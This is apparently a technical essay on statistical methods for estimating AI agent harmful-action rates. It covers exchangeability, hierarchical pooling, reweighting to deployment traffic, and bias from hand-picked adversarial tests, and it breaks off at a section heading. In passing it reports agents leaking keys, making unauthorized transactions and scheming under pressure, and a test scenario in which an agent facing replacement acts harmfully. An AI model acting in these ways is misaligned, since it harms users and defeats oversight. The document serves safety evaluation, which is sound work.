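# Exchangeability of Test Scenarios and Reweighting Agent Failure Rates to Deployment Traffic

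## Test scenarios, deployment traffic and the failure rate to be estimated

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a browser or a payment system, and to software that lets it act step by step until a task ends. Before releasing an agent, developers usually construct situations in which it could take a harmful action, run it in them and count how often it does. They tend to report the result as a single percentage. But users give the agent different tasks, in different proportions. Whether the percentage applies to those tasks depends on how the tested situations compare with those that arise in use, and on what one may assume about situations nobody tested.

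The harmful actions in question are mostly mundane. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give the examples of leaking API keys (the passwords that programs use), deleting important databases and installing a malicious package. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, also lists 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered. Destructive shell commands were among the mechanisms, and 87 of the failures caused actual harm. The registry shows that such failures happen, but it cannot be used to estimate how often, because it does not count the tasks on which agents behaved well. Its intervals therefore describe the selected records and not the risk in deployment.

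### Scenarios, families and trials

A scenario is one test situation, fully specified by the instructions, the tools and the starting state of the environment. Scenarios that share one kind of task or temptation, such as credentials left within the agent's reach, form a scenario family. A trial is one run of the agent on one scenario. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, marks the trial as a failure if the agent took the specified harmful action. The failure rate is the probability that a trial, or a real task, ends in such a failure.

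Terminology varies across the literature, and the same word can mean different things. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) calls a single test situation a "task" and an attempt at it a "trial". *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) reserves "scenario" for a whole business setting with its tools, "instance" for a single task and "sample" for a run.

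The grader can greatly affect the measured failure rate. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and then 95% after staff fixed faulty grading and ambiguous task descriptions and made the software around the model less restrictive. CORE-Bench measures skill, but the same errors can affect a count of harmful actions. Anthropic also recommends a clean environment for every trial, because leftover files or cached data can make several trials fail for one shared reason, and those trials are then no longer independent evidence.

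### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer tests an agent on four scenario families, running 200 trials per family, each on a different scenario. After release, the developer examines the deployment traffic, meaning the tasks that users and systems give the agent, and calculates the deployment mix, the share of that traffic in each family. The traffic includes one family that the developer didn't test, sending payments.

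| Scenario family | Trials | Failures | Observed failure rate | Share of deployment traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ambiguous file clean-up | 200 | 6 | 3% | 8% |
| B: credentials within reach | 200 | 10 | 5% | 1.5% |
| C: strong goal conflict | 200 | 24 | 12% | 0.5% |
| D: routine code edits | 200 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| E: sending payments | 0 | none observed | unknown | 10% |

The agent failed in 40 of 800 trials across the four tested families, a pooled failure rate of 5%. Each family got the same number of trials, so each has a weight of one quarter in the pooled rate. Strong goal conflict makes up one in 200 real tasks, so its weight in the pooled rate is fifty times its share of deployment traffic. When weighted by the deployment mix, the observed failure rates of the four tested families add up to less than half a percentage point, and payments add an unknown amount.

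Although the agent had no failures in 200 trials of routine code edits, its true failure rate there could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, then 200 independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a general version to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication: for more than 30 cases without an event, the upper limit is 3/n. They credit the formula to Hanley, and the 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded. Since routine edits make up 80% of the traffic, this uncertainty could matter more to users than all 24 failures under goal conflict.

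### Three failure rates behind one number

The developer's 5% can serve as an estimate of three quantities, and it is not equally good for each.

The narrowest target is the suite failure rate, the average probability of failure over exactly the 800 scenarios in the test suite. It is the right target for comparing a new version of the agent with the old one on the same test. The only randomness comes from the agent's behaviour varying between runs, so repeated trials can make the estimate as precise as the budget allows. One can even skip many of the scenarios and still estimate the rate for the whole suite. *HSPR* (2026) presents a hierarchical model for software agents that estimates the score on a full benchmark from runs on 5 to 20% of its tasks, with errors that shrink as the share grows.

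The similar-scenario failure rate is a wider target, covering all the scenarios that the same writers might have produced under the same brief. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, applies explicit statistical models to this problem. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", on the broader universe of similar ones. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in the selection of questions. In results for 22 language models, some pairs differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore correctly report that one model beat another on the test without having good evidence that it would do so on a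 new test of the same kind.

Milletarì and Kundu derive the size of the difference. Suppose an evaluator draws M scenarios independently from a population and runs each N times. Write v for the variance of the true rates across scenarios, and q for the average of ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is a scenario's true rate. The variance of the overall average is then

v/M + q/(N·M)

More runs per scenario shrink only the second term, so reducing the first requires more scenarios. In their simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate is 0.48. An analyst who treats the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gets a standard error of 0.025. The correct standard error for the population of tasks is 0.073, almost three times as large. For the fixed set of 20 tasks, only run-to-run variation matters, and the standard error is 0.020.

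The deployment failure rate, which is the rate users experience, is the probability that a task drawn from deployment traffic ends in the harmful action. Li and colleagues assume a fixed distribution of deployment inputs, which may be tasks, prompt openings or environment states, and define the risk they want to control as a probability under that distribution. Building a test suite does not guarantee that its scenarios follow such a distribution. Milletarì and Kundu warn that additional attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix. Additional scenarios cannot correct it either if the same writers produce them under the same brief.

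Their two-task example shows how much the task mix alone can change a success rate. An agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on one task and 0.8 on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the population, overall success is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. If the shares are swapped, it is 65%. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) similarly point out in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that a model with a poor overall rank can become dominant when certain tasks get more weight.

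So the gap between the similar-scenario failure rate and the deployment failure rate is not sampling error, and a confidence interval around the 5% does not account for it. Anthropic lists false confidence as a drawback of automated tests that do not match real usage, and treats monitoring of the live system as the ground truth on how agents perform. But monitoring finds problems only after they reach users. Before release, the developer has to calculate the deployment failure rate from the rates of the separate families, so it is important to estimate those rates well.

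### Partial pooling and shrinkage

Complete pooling and no pooling are two obvious ways to estimate several rates at once, and both have faults. A case study for the statistical modelling language Stan applies them to the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players in the 1970 season, with the rest of the season held back as a check. Complete pooling assumes that all players have the same chance of a hit, and estimates it at 27%, with an 80% interval from 25 to 29%. This estimate is precise but almost certainly wrong for the individual players. No pooling estimates each player's chance from that player's at-bats alone. It puts Roberto Clemente, who had 18 hits, at 40%, with an interval from 31 to 50%, and Max Alvis, who had 7 hits, at 17%.

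Over the rest of the season Clemente hit in 35% of at-bats and Alvis in 20%. Both rates moved towards the middle, as one would expect when an extreme early record is partly luck. This holds on the whole but not for every player, since Billy Williams went from 22% to 33%, well past the group average. Partial pooling builds this expectation into the estimate. It assumes that each player has an individual rate drawn from a common population, and the analyst estimates the population along with the individual rates. The more the players appear to differ, the less the model pools them. Complete pooling corresponds to a population variance of zero, and no pooling corresponds to an infinite variance.

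For agent tests, replace players by scenario families and hits by failures. Let yⱼ be the number of failures in the nⱼ trials of family j, and pⱼ the family's true failure rate. The model has three lines:

yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

θⱼ = log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ))

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The binomial line is the likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible count of failures if the trials are independent and all have failure probability pⱼ. The middle line converts the rate into log-odds, a scale without limits in either direction: 50% becomes 0, 12% becomes about −2.0, 5% becomes about −2.9, and rates near zero approach minus infinity. A normal distribution is workable on this scale, though it would make little sense for percentages close to zero. The last line gives the families' log-odds a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, which measures the spread between families.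 A Bayesian analysis adds prior distributions for μ and τ and estimates all the parameters together. Using the same normal distribution for every family treats the families as interchangeable before anyone has seen their results, a judgement that statisticians call exchangeability.

The estimate for each family lies between its own observed rate and the centre of the population. This shift towards the centre is called shrinkage, and its size depends on the number of trials and on the spread. For example, if the centre is 5% and the spread is 1, a family one standard deviation above the centre has 2.7 times the odds of failure at the centre. The most probable log-odds for goal conflict then correspond to a rate of 11.5%, slightly below the observed 12%. The estimate for routine code edits rises from 0 to 0.9%. If the developer had run only 25 goal-conflict trials and seen 3 failures, also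 12%, the goal-conflict estimate would drop to 9.3%, because with fewer trials the observed rate gets less weight relative to the population.

Reducing the spread to 0.3 with the same counts lowers the estimate for goal conflict to 8.7% and raises the estimate for routine code edits to 3.0%. Routine code edits make up most of the traffic, and 3.0% is twice the upper limit that their own 200 failure-free trials support. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the spread, and four families provide little evidence about it.

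### HiBayES

Researchers used hierarchical models in AI evaluation before 2025. Longjohn and colleagues fitted a close relative of the model above to a benchmark of image tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced such models to AI evaluation as a general toolkit, with software and a step-by-step workflow. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. *HiBayES* describes test data as nested, with repeated runs within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. Its models partially pool at each level.

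Their first example has the three-line structure given above, with correct answers in place of failures. It compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A plain average over all the questions leans heavily towards reasoning because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains. This removes the effect of how many questions each domain happens to have, but equal weighting does not reflect what users ask for either. An evaluator who wants the deployment failure rate still has to get the mix of tasks in deployment from another source.

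Luettgau and colleagues claim that the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where conventional methods need roughly 20 to 30 in each group. They want to use small samples partly because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars in computation. It is plausible that the estimates are stable, because shrinkage reduces how much a small group's estimate varies. Whether they are also more accurate depends on how similar the groups are, and the worked examples are a weak test of this because all three have many observations. The first two use thousands of answers, and the third, on the agent benchmark GAIA, has 11,650 observations in all, though only 10 repeats per task and model setting.

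The choice of prior becomes important here. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the between-domain spread is a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1, which puts about 95% of its weight on spreads below 0.2. This does little harm with thousands of answers per domain. With the invented counts above, a rough calculation under the same prior gives a spread of 0.2 to 0.3, so the overestimate for routine code edits is roughly the same as with a spread of 0.3. Anyone applying the framework to rare failures in a handful of families should choose a wider prior and report how much the answer changes with the prior.

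The GAIA data also bear on whether to repeat test scenarios or add new ones. On most of the 165 tasks, the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time. A plain binomial model fits this pattern badly because it assumes that runs with the same settings share one success rate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a beta-binomial model for agents, in which each task has its own rate drawn from a shared distribution, and it fitted their data better. If harmful actions follow the same all-or-nothing pattern, ten runs of one scenario give hardly more information than one run, and 200 trials on 20 scenarios would be much weaker evidence than the 200 different scenarios per family assumed in the example. The HiBayES examples cannot show whether harmful actions do follow this pattern. They all measure skill, on tests with many successes and many failures, whereas a developer counting harmful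 actions may have only six failures, or none.

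## What pooling assumes: exchangeable scenario families

Partial pooling lets failures under goal conflict raise the estimated failure rate for routine code edits, where the agent never failed. The judgement that the families are exchangeable justifies sharing evidence this way. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but it is still inconsistent with much of what developers usually know about their own tests.

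### Finite and infinite exchangeability

A set of n quantities, such as the outcomes of n trials or the failure rates of n families, is exchangeable if relabelling them in any order leaves the analyst's joint probability distribution for them unchanged. In the worked example, the analyst would have to consider, before testing, failure rates of 3% for file clean-up and 12% for goal conflict to be as likely as the reverse. This is finite exchangeability, because it concerns a fixed number of quantities. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) uses a stronger condition, infinite exchangeability, in which the quantities belong to an endless sequence whose first n members are exchangeable for every n.

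Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable quantities need not be independent. Suppose a developer thinks a new agent is equally likely to be careful, with a failure rate of 2%, or careless, with a rate of 10%. The first trial then has a 6% chance of failing. If it fails, the agent is probably careless, and the probability that the second trial fails rises to 8.7%. The order of the trials makes no difference, so they are exchangeable, but they are also dependent. If they were independent, the developer could not learn from them, because no number of failures would change the forecast for the next trial.

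Dependence can also be negative. Suppose exactly one of four scenarios contains a working trap and the developer has no idea which. Each is equally likely to contain it, but finding it in one rules out the other three. Lin and colleagues give the general result that any two draws without replacement from N fixed values with variance σ² have covariance −σ²/(N − 1).

Quantities in an infinitely exchangeable sequence cannot be negatively correlated. If n quantities each have variance σ² and every pair has covariance c, their sum has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)c. A variance cannot be negative, so c must be at least −σ²/(n − 1). In an infinite sequence this must hold for every n, and the limit approaches zero as n grows, so c cannot be negative. With only four families, finite exchangeability allows correlations as low as −1/3.

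### De Finetti's theorem and the common population

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who introduced the term, proved in 1937 that an infinitely exchangeable sequence has a simple structure. It behaves as if someone first picked a probability distribution at random and then drew every quantity independently from it. For trials that either fail or pass, the distribution is just a failure rate p. The probability of a particular sequence of n trials with s failures is then

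P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(p)

where F describes the analyst's uncertainty about p. For the developer who was unsure whether the agent was careful or careless, F puts half its weight on 2% and half on 10%. The theorem also explains why the covariance is never negative. Once p is fixed the trials are independent, so they covary only through the shared uncertainty about p. Lin and colleagues prove that the covariance equals the variance of the conditional mean, which in this example is 0.04², or 0.0016.

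The hierarchical model applies the theorem twice. If the trials within family j are exchangeable, they behave like independent trials with an unknown failure rate pⱼ, which gives the binomial line of the model. If the families' log-odds are also exchangeable, they behave like independent draws from an unknown common distribution, hence the phrase "draws from a common population". Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, describes the combined structure as partial exchangeability, in which trials are interchangeable within a family but not necessarily across families.

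The course notes *Chapter 5 Hierarchical Model* point out that a hierarchical model assumes particular functional forms as well as exchangeability. The normal distribution for log-odds is one such form. The theorem does not determine the population's shape, and four families are too few to check whether it is normal.

The theorem also requires the analyst to regard the four families as the start of a list that could continue indefinitely. The common population then consists of the families that would fill the rest of the list. If the test writers would produce those families, the model describes what these writers produce, which may differ greatly from what users bring.

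### The variance of a pooled mean

The earlier formula for the variance of an average over M tasks with N runs each, v/M + q/(N·M), assumes such a common population. Here v is again the variance of the true rates across tasks, and q the average of ρ(1 − ρ). Milletarì and Kundu derive the formula from the law of total variance. If ρᵢ is the true rate on task i and p̄ the average of the observed rates, the law splits the variance of p̄ into two parts:

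Var(p̄) = Var(E[p̄ | ρ₁, …, ρ_M]) + E[Var(p̄ | ρ₁, …, ρ_M)]

With the true rates fixed, the expected value of p̄ is their average. These rates are M independent draws, so the first part of the variance is v/M. The second part comes from the runs, since the observed rate on task i has variance ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)/N around ρᵢ. The mean of this within-task variance is q/N, and averaging over M tasks divides it by M. The total is therefore (v + q/N)/M, where v is the between-task variance and q/N is the mean within-task variance.

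Milletarì and Kundu also derive this result from covariances. Two runs of the same task share a true rate, so their covariance is v, and runs of different tasks have zero covariance. An analyst who treats all N·M runs as separate tasks leaves out the covariances between runs of the same task, which is why the standard error is 0.025 instead of 0.073 in their simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task.

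The simulated true rates were uniform between 0 and 1, so v is 1/12 and q is 1/6. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.068 for 20 runs per task and 0.065 for 100. (The 0.073 is an estimate from one simulated data set.) The mistaken calculation would give about 0.011 for 100 runs per task, and it becomes more misleading as the number of runs per task increases.

The same decomposition applies one level up, where the units are groups of tasks. In the worked example, the observed failure rates of 3%, 5%, 12% and 0% have a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points. If the four families are draws from a population of families, the pooled rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Treating the 800 trials as independent, with one failure rate, gives a standard error of 0.8 points. The 2.5-point figure is still rough, because four families are too few to estimate the spread across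 the population well.

Milletarì and Kundu warn that independent draws from a common population are a modelling assumption, and that building a benchmark does not guarantee it holds. Deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different sampling model. Safety suites often contain both kinds, because writers choose situations that might provoke a failure and then write variants of the ones that do.

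### Diagnostics on MMLU

Test data can show whether some consequences of exchangeability hold. Lin and colleagues ran six small open models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen series on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models with 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects. Their statistical model treats subjects as exchangeable within each of four domains: STEM, humanities, social science and other. It treats questions within a subject as independent given the language model's accuracy on that subject.

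If a language model has a stable accuracy on each subject, two random halves of the subject's questions should give similar estimates of it. Lin and colleagues split every subject 500 times and correlated the two halves' accuracies across the subjects in each domain. Negative correlations would have counted against the statistical model, but the mean correlations ranged from 0.659 (Qwen3 0.6B on STEM) to 0.946 (Gemma 3 4B on humanities).

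A second check looked at which subjects are relatively easy or hard for the same language models, after subtracting each model's overall level. It found some structure within domains, but it also showed that the domains are coarse. For example, college biology and college mathematics are both STEM but require different skills. With only six language models, this check is purely descriptive.

The correlations are good evidence of stable differences in accuracy between subjects. They are much weaker evidence of exchangeability, because they would be just as high if an analyst could have predicted which subjects would be hard from their names. Lin and colleagues say that their diagnostics test necessary consequences of exchangeability and do not prove it. A developer with four scenario families could hardly use the split-half check, because the correlation would be calculated from only four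 points.

The stable differences between subjects greatly increase the uncertainty. When Lin and colleagues treated all the answers as independent, the 95% intervals for the average subject score extended 0.72 to 0.83 percentage points either side. Under their hierarchical model, the intervals extended 3.29 to 5.26 points. Part of the increase comes from the method, which uses a conservative bound where the conventional interval uses a normal approximation, but most of it seems to come from the differences between subjects. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across the 57 subjects is 15.5 points, so a normal approximation gives an interval of about 4 points either side (1.96 × 15.5/√57), compared with 0.75 under independence and 5.26 under the conservative bound.

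The shared uncertainty cancels when estimating the score on the fixed benchmark. A random subset of 5,000 questions then gives the full score to within 1.54 points, with at least 95% probability. The equivalent in agent testing is estimating the suite's failure rate from a random subset of its scenarios. The wider intervals apply to claims about subjects or scenario families outside the test.

### Ignorance or sampling

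Statisticians have long disagreed about what someone claims by assuming exchangeability. In 1972 Oscar Kempthorne objected to an exchangeable prior for schools because records showed that "schools differ widely". The blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) describes his objection and argues that he was treating exchangeability as a substantive claim about the schools. Exchangeable schools do not have to be alike, since a large estimated spread between them leads to little pooling.

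This answers only half of the objection. Schools can differ widely and still be exchangeable, but not if we already know which ones do better. *Section 7. Hierarchical models and exchangeability*, a set of notes on the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* by Gelman and colleagues, says the prior must treat parameters symmetrically if nothing except the data distinguishes them and there is no way to order or group them. The textbook summarizes this as "in practice, ignorance implies exchangeability".

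*BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6* works through a textbook example in which the prior is exchangeable even though some of the units are known to differ. A student receives the divorce rates of seven out of eight US states and has to predict the eighth. The student knows that the eight include Utah, where the rate is probably very low, and Nevada, where it is probably very high, but the figures are not labeled by state. The prior must still be exchangeable, because the student cannot tell which figure belongs to which state. If the figures were labeled, the prior would no longer be exchangeable.

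The example also shows why finite and infinite exchangeability differ in practice. There is only one Utah, so observing one very low rate makes a second less likely. Independent draws from a common population cannot reproduce this exactly, because they could include Utah more than once.

Before testing, most developers would have expected from the family names in the worked example that strong goal conflict would produce more failures than routine code edits. They would therefore not have considered the two families exchangeable, and a model that pulls both estimated failure rates towards one centre discards that prior knowledge.

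Drawing scenarios at random from a list gives a firmer basis, because the symmetry then follows from the procedure and people with different background knowledge can all accept it. In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1979, published as a journal article in 1981), Lindley and Novick make a similar point about assigning treatments at random. They regard exchangeability as a personal judgement and consider random assignment useful but not strictly necessary, because a careful deliberate assignment can support the same judgement. The advantage of random assignment is that it convinces most people, not only the experimenter. They add that it still involves judgement, since scientists inspect a random assignment before using it and discard one with an obvious pattern.

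Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, argue that judgements of similarity are more basic than judgements of probability. They ask how far data can support judgements of similarity and how far these must rest on "pure faith". Formally, then, exchangeability depends on what the analyst knows, and sampling is one reason to accept it. The reason matters a great deal for a published failure rate, because a reader who knows more about the scenarios than the analyst's model includes need not treat them as exchangeable.

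### Recorded features and conditional exchangeability

An analyst who knows something relevant about the units can include it in the model. Units are conditionally exchangeable if those with the same recorded features are exchangeable with one another. Lindley and Novick use an invented medical data set of 80 patients to show what difference this makes.

| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
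|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The treatment looks better overall but worse for both men and women, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It arises because most of the treated patients were men, who recover more often than women with or without treatment. Lindley and Novick consider a new patient of unknown sex from a population that is half male. They judge the patient's recovery exchangeable with that of study patients of the same sex and treatment, but they don't judge the patient's sex exchangeable with theirs. The chance of recovery is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% with treatment, and 50% without it. Pooling leads to the wrong recommendation because it weights men and women by their proportions in each study group. A pooled failure rate likewise weights scenario families by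 their proportions in the test suite.

However, adding features is not always right. Lindley and Novick keep the same numbers but replace the treatments with two varieties of a plant, recovery with high yield, and sex with height. One variety has the higher yield overall but the lower yield among both tall and short plants. The overall comparison is correct here because the variety affects how tall the plant grows. Since the numbers are the same in both examples, we cannot tell from the numbers alone which features to condition on.

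For agents, the equivalent of sex is a feature fixed before the run, such as whether the environment contains credentials. A developer can use such features to define scenario families. The number of commands the agent runs is more like height, since it results partly from the agent's own behaviour, and defining families by it would adjust away part of the behaviour under test.

Stern (2019), in *Bayesian Statistical Analysis (Part 2)*, a set of lecture slides, gives the corresponding change to the hierarchical model. Quantities that do not seem exchangeable may become so after conditioning on all the available information, as in a regression. For scenario families with a recorded feature xⱼ, the population line becomes

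θⱼ ~ Normal(μ + βxⱼ, τ²)

so that families with different features have different centres.

Suppose the developer records whether a scenario offers a temptation, as credentials within reach and goal conflict do but file clean-up and routine code edits do not. The pooled failure rate is 8.5% for the two scenarios with a temptation and 1.5% for the two without. With these rates as centres and a spread of 0.3, the estimate for goal conflict is 10.6%, compared with 8.7% under a shared centre of 5%. The estimate for routine code edits falls from 3.0% to 1.2%, which is below the upper limit of 1.5% from its own trials.

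Each additional feature makes the assumed symmetry between families more plausible but leaves fewer families to pool. Here each centre is already estimated from only two families, and a model with enough features to make every family unique would not pool at all.

### Tested families and deployment families

A developer who uses a hierarchical model to describe deployment assumes that the tested families are exchangeable with one another and also with the families in deployment traffic. The second assumption is stronger, because exchangeability across the whole collection implies exchangeability within any part of it, but not the reverse.

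Lindley and Novick build this distinction into their definitions. They describe inference as a step from data on a set of units to a statement about a further unit, and complain that standard procedures deal mainly with the data and tend to leave out its connection to the further unit. A further unit is exchangeable with a set of n only if all n + 1 units are exchangeable together. In one example, doctors have records of a disease and a diagnostic test for 100 patients, and the new patient comes from a different city. The disease may be more common there, or take a different form. Either difference can mean that the new patient is not exchangeable with the 100, even if those 100 are exchangeable among themselves.

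The same thing can happen with scenario families. Suppose one team writes 20 families under one brief, and nobody can tell beforehand which will produce more failures. Their log-odds of failure are drawn from a normal distribution centred on a failure rate of 5%. Deployment families come from users, who were not trying to tempt the agent, and their log-odds have the same spread but a centre two units lower, at 0.7%. Relabelling the 20 tested families leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the first assumption holds, but swapping a tested family with a deployment family changes it, so the second fails.

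A larger suite from the same team would not reveal the problem. The split-half correlations could still be very high, because they compare test scenarios only with other test scenarios. Selecting scenarios because they made an agent fail separates the two centres especially directly.

In the worked example, the second assumption matters both within families and between them. Families A to D occur in both the test and the traffic, so the developer needs each family's test scenarios to be exchangeable with its real tasks. This would fail for family B if the test writers left credentials in plain view and users usually keep them in a configuration file. The developer has no trials of sending payments, so any estimate for payments from the fitted population assumes that this family, which users brought and the test writers left out, is exchangeable with the four that the writers chose.

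## How adversarial and hand-picked tests break the assumption

Developers rarely draw safety scenarios at random. They choose which scenario families to include, write each scenario to tempt the agent, keep the ones that produced failures, and often search for worse ones. These decisions affect the average failure rate, the spread between families and the range of situations the suite covers. Weighting families by their share of deployment traffic corrects some of the resulting error, but it cannot correct errors within a family.

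### Choosing which families to write

Test writers usually start with families in which they expect the agent to fail, which raises the pooled rate. This also tends to narrow the measured spread, because the families they leave out are mostly routine ones with failure rates near zero. If the developer in the worked example had skipped routine code edits, the pooled rate would have been 6.7% instead of 5%, and the standard deviation of the families' observed log-odds would have been about 0.75. With routine code edits included, the standard deviation is at least 0.92 for any failure rate in that family up to 1.5%, the highest rate consistent with its trials.

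Both errors carry over into a hierarchical model. It pulls each estimate towards a centre that is too high, and does so too strongly because the families look more alike than they are.

If a test suite contains too many scenarios from one family, the developer can correct for this by weighting that family's failure rate by its share of traffic. But if the suite has no scenarios from a family, such as sending payments, the developer has no measured failure rate to weight.

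### Writing scenarios to tempt the agent

Within a family of scenarios, test writers add deadlines, conflicting goals or signs that nobody is watching. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives models simulated tools that they can use to take risky actions. On standard tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had rates of risky action of 2.2% and 7.8%, but under operational pressure the rates for such models rose as high as 59.3%. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies long-term goals, pressure, hints and oversight to find out what causes agents to scheme, and warns against treating its rates as estimates of how often agents scheme in deployment.

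A developer could correct for temptation by subtracting one constant only if temptation raised every family's log-odds by the same amount, leaving the spread unchanged. Results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggest that changes to the set-up affect families unevenly. OpenAI tested its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions gave it chances to go wrong. Without a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the model made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and leaked data in 14.1%. With the policy, the rates were 7.4% and 8.8%. The policy therefore lowered the log-odds by 2.0 for transactions but only 0.5 for leaks, leaving leaks slightly more common. These results are for a safeguard, but there is little reason to expect temptations to act more evenly.

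These tests also reduce coverage because they leave out the ordinary versions of a task. If every test scenario in the family "credentials within reach" makes the task nearly impossible without the password, the suite omits the real tasks in which the password is available but the agent has no reason to use it.

### Keeping the scenarios that caused failures

Even tempting scenarios often produce no unsanctioned behaviour. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) report that the first versions of their tests typically produced none, so they modified the tests until some appeared. OpenAI likewise built some of its safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly.

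An invented example shows how large the resulting bias can be. A developer writes 1,000 candidate scenarios for one family. The agent fails 0.1% of the time in 900 of them and 10% of the time in the other 100, so the true mean failure rate is 1.09%. The developer doesn't know which are which, runs each candidate 10 times and keeps those with at least one failure. A scenario with failure rate ρ is kept with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)¹⁰, which is about 1% for the safer kind and 65% for the riskier kind. The expected result is as follows.

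| Scenarios | Failing 0.1% of the time | Failing 10% of the time | Mean true failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 900 | 100 | 1.09% |
| Kept | 9 | 65 | 8.8% |
| Discarded | 891 | 35 | 0.47% |

The kept scenarios fail eight times as often as the family as a whole. If the developer also counts the pilot runs as test results, the measured rate is even higher. The 10,000 pilot runs contain about 109 failures, all in the 74 kept scenarios, so the failure rate across those scenarios' 740 pilot runs is 14.7%. Fresh runs of the kept scenarios remove the effect of chance in the pilot and lower the rate to 8.8%, but not to 1.09%, because the kept scenarios really are riskier than the others. The developer could have gotten the correct rate for the family, 1.09%, from the full set of pilot runs.

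With a single pilot run per scenario, the mean of the kept set has a simple form. If m is the true mean and v the variance of the true rates across scenarios, it is

m + v/m

or 9.2% here. Selection does no harm if every scenario has the same failure rate, and it does most harm when failures concentrate in a few scenarios. With 100 pilot runs per scenario the mean of the kept set is 5.4%, because more of the safer scenarios fail at least once. The reported failure rate therefore depends on the length of the pilot, which has nothing to do with users.

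Weighting by family does not correct this error, because the weight multiplies the right and wrong failure rates equally. If the family makes up 1.5% of traffic, it should add 0.016 percentage points to the deployment failure rate, but the estimate based on the kept scenarios adds 0.13 points.

Selection also makes families look more alike. If a second family has only 10 scenarios of the riskier kind among 1,000 candidates, its true mean failure rate is 0.2%, and the odds of failure in the first family are 5.5 times as high. After the same pilot, the second family's kept scenarios have a mean failure rate of 4.0%, and the odds ratio falls to 2.3. A hierarchical model fitted to the kept scenarios would underestimate the spread between families and pool them too strongly.

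Comparisons between agents can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a new agent also has a mean failure rate of 1.09%, but its 100 risky scenarios are unrelated to the old agent's. On scenarios chosen because the old agent had failed on them, the new agent fails 1.09% of the time and the old one 8.8%, so the new agent looks eight times safer even though their mean failure rates are equal. Real agents share many weaknesses, which reduces the effect. OpenAI acknowledges the effect in one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI expected its older models to do worse because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

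Järviniemi and colleagues describe a related error, which they call circular analysis. Suppose a researcher writes a scenario in which the agent faces replacement, sees no failures and revises it until some occur. The researcher then removes the threat, and the failures become rarer. This doesn't show that the agent was protecting itself, because the researcher tuned the scenario with the threat in place, and almost any change would probably have reduced the failures. To limit this error, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out each revision on randomly chosen combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models. They also report how much each condition changes the odds of failure and place less weight on the absolute rates.

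Selecting tasks by past results can work well when the aim is to rank agents. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only tasks solved in 30 to 70% of earlier attempts, which cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70%. Across several ways of holding out agents for testing, the best selection methods gave rank correlations with the full benchmark of 0.90 to 0.96. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less stable, and the share of variance they explained dropped from 0.90 to 0.54 in the least favourable comparison. Ndzomga's filter uses the results of many agents, so no single agent's bad luck determines the selection, and the tasks measure skill. A developer who selects tasks because one agent acted harmfully on them has less reason to trust even the ranking.

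### Searching for worse scenarios

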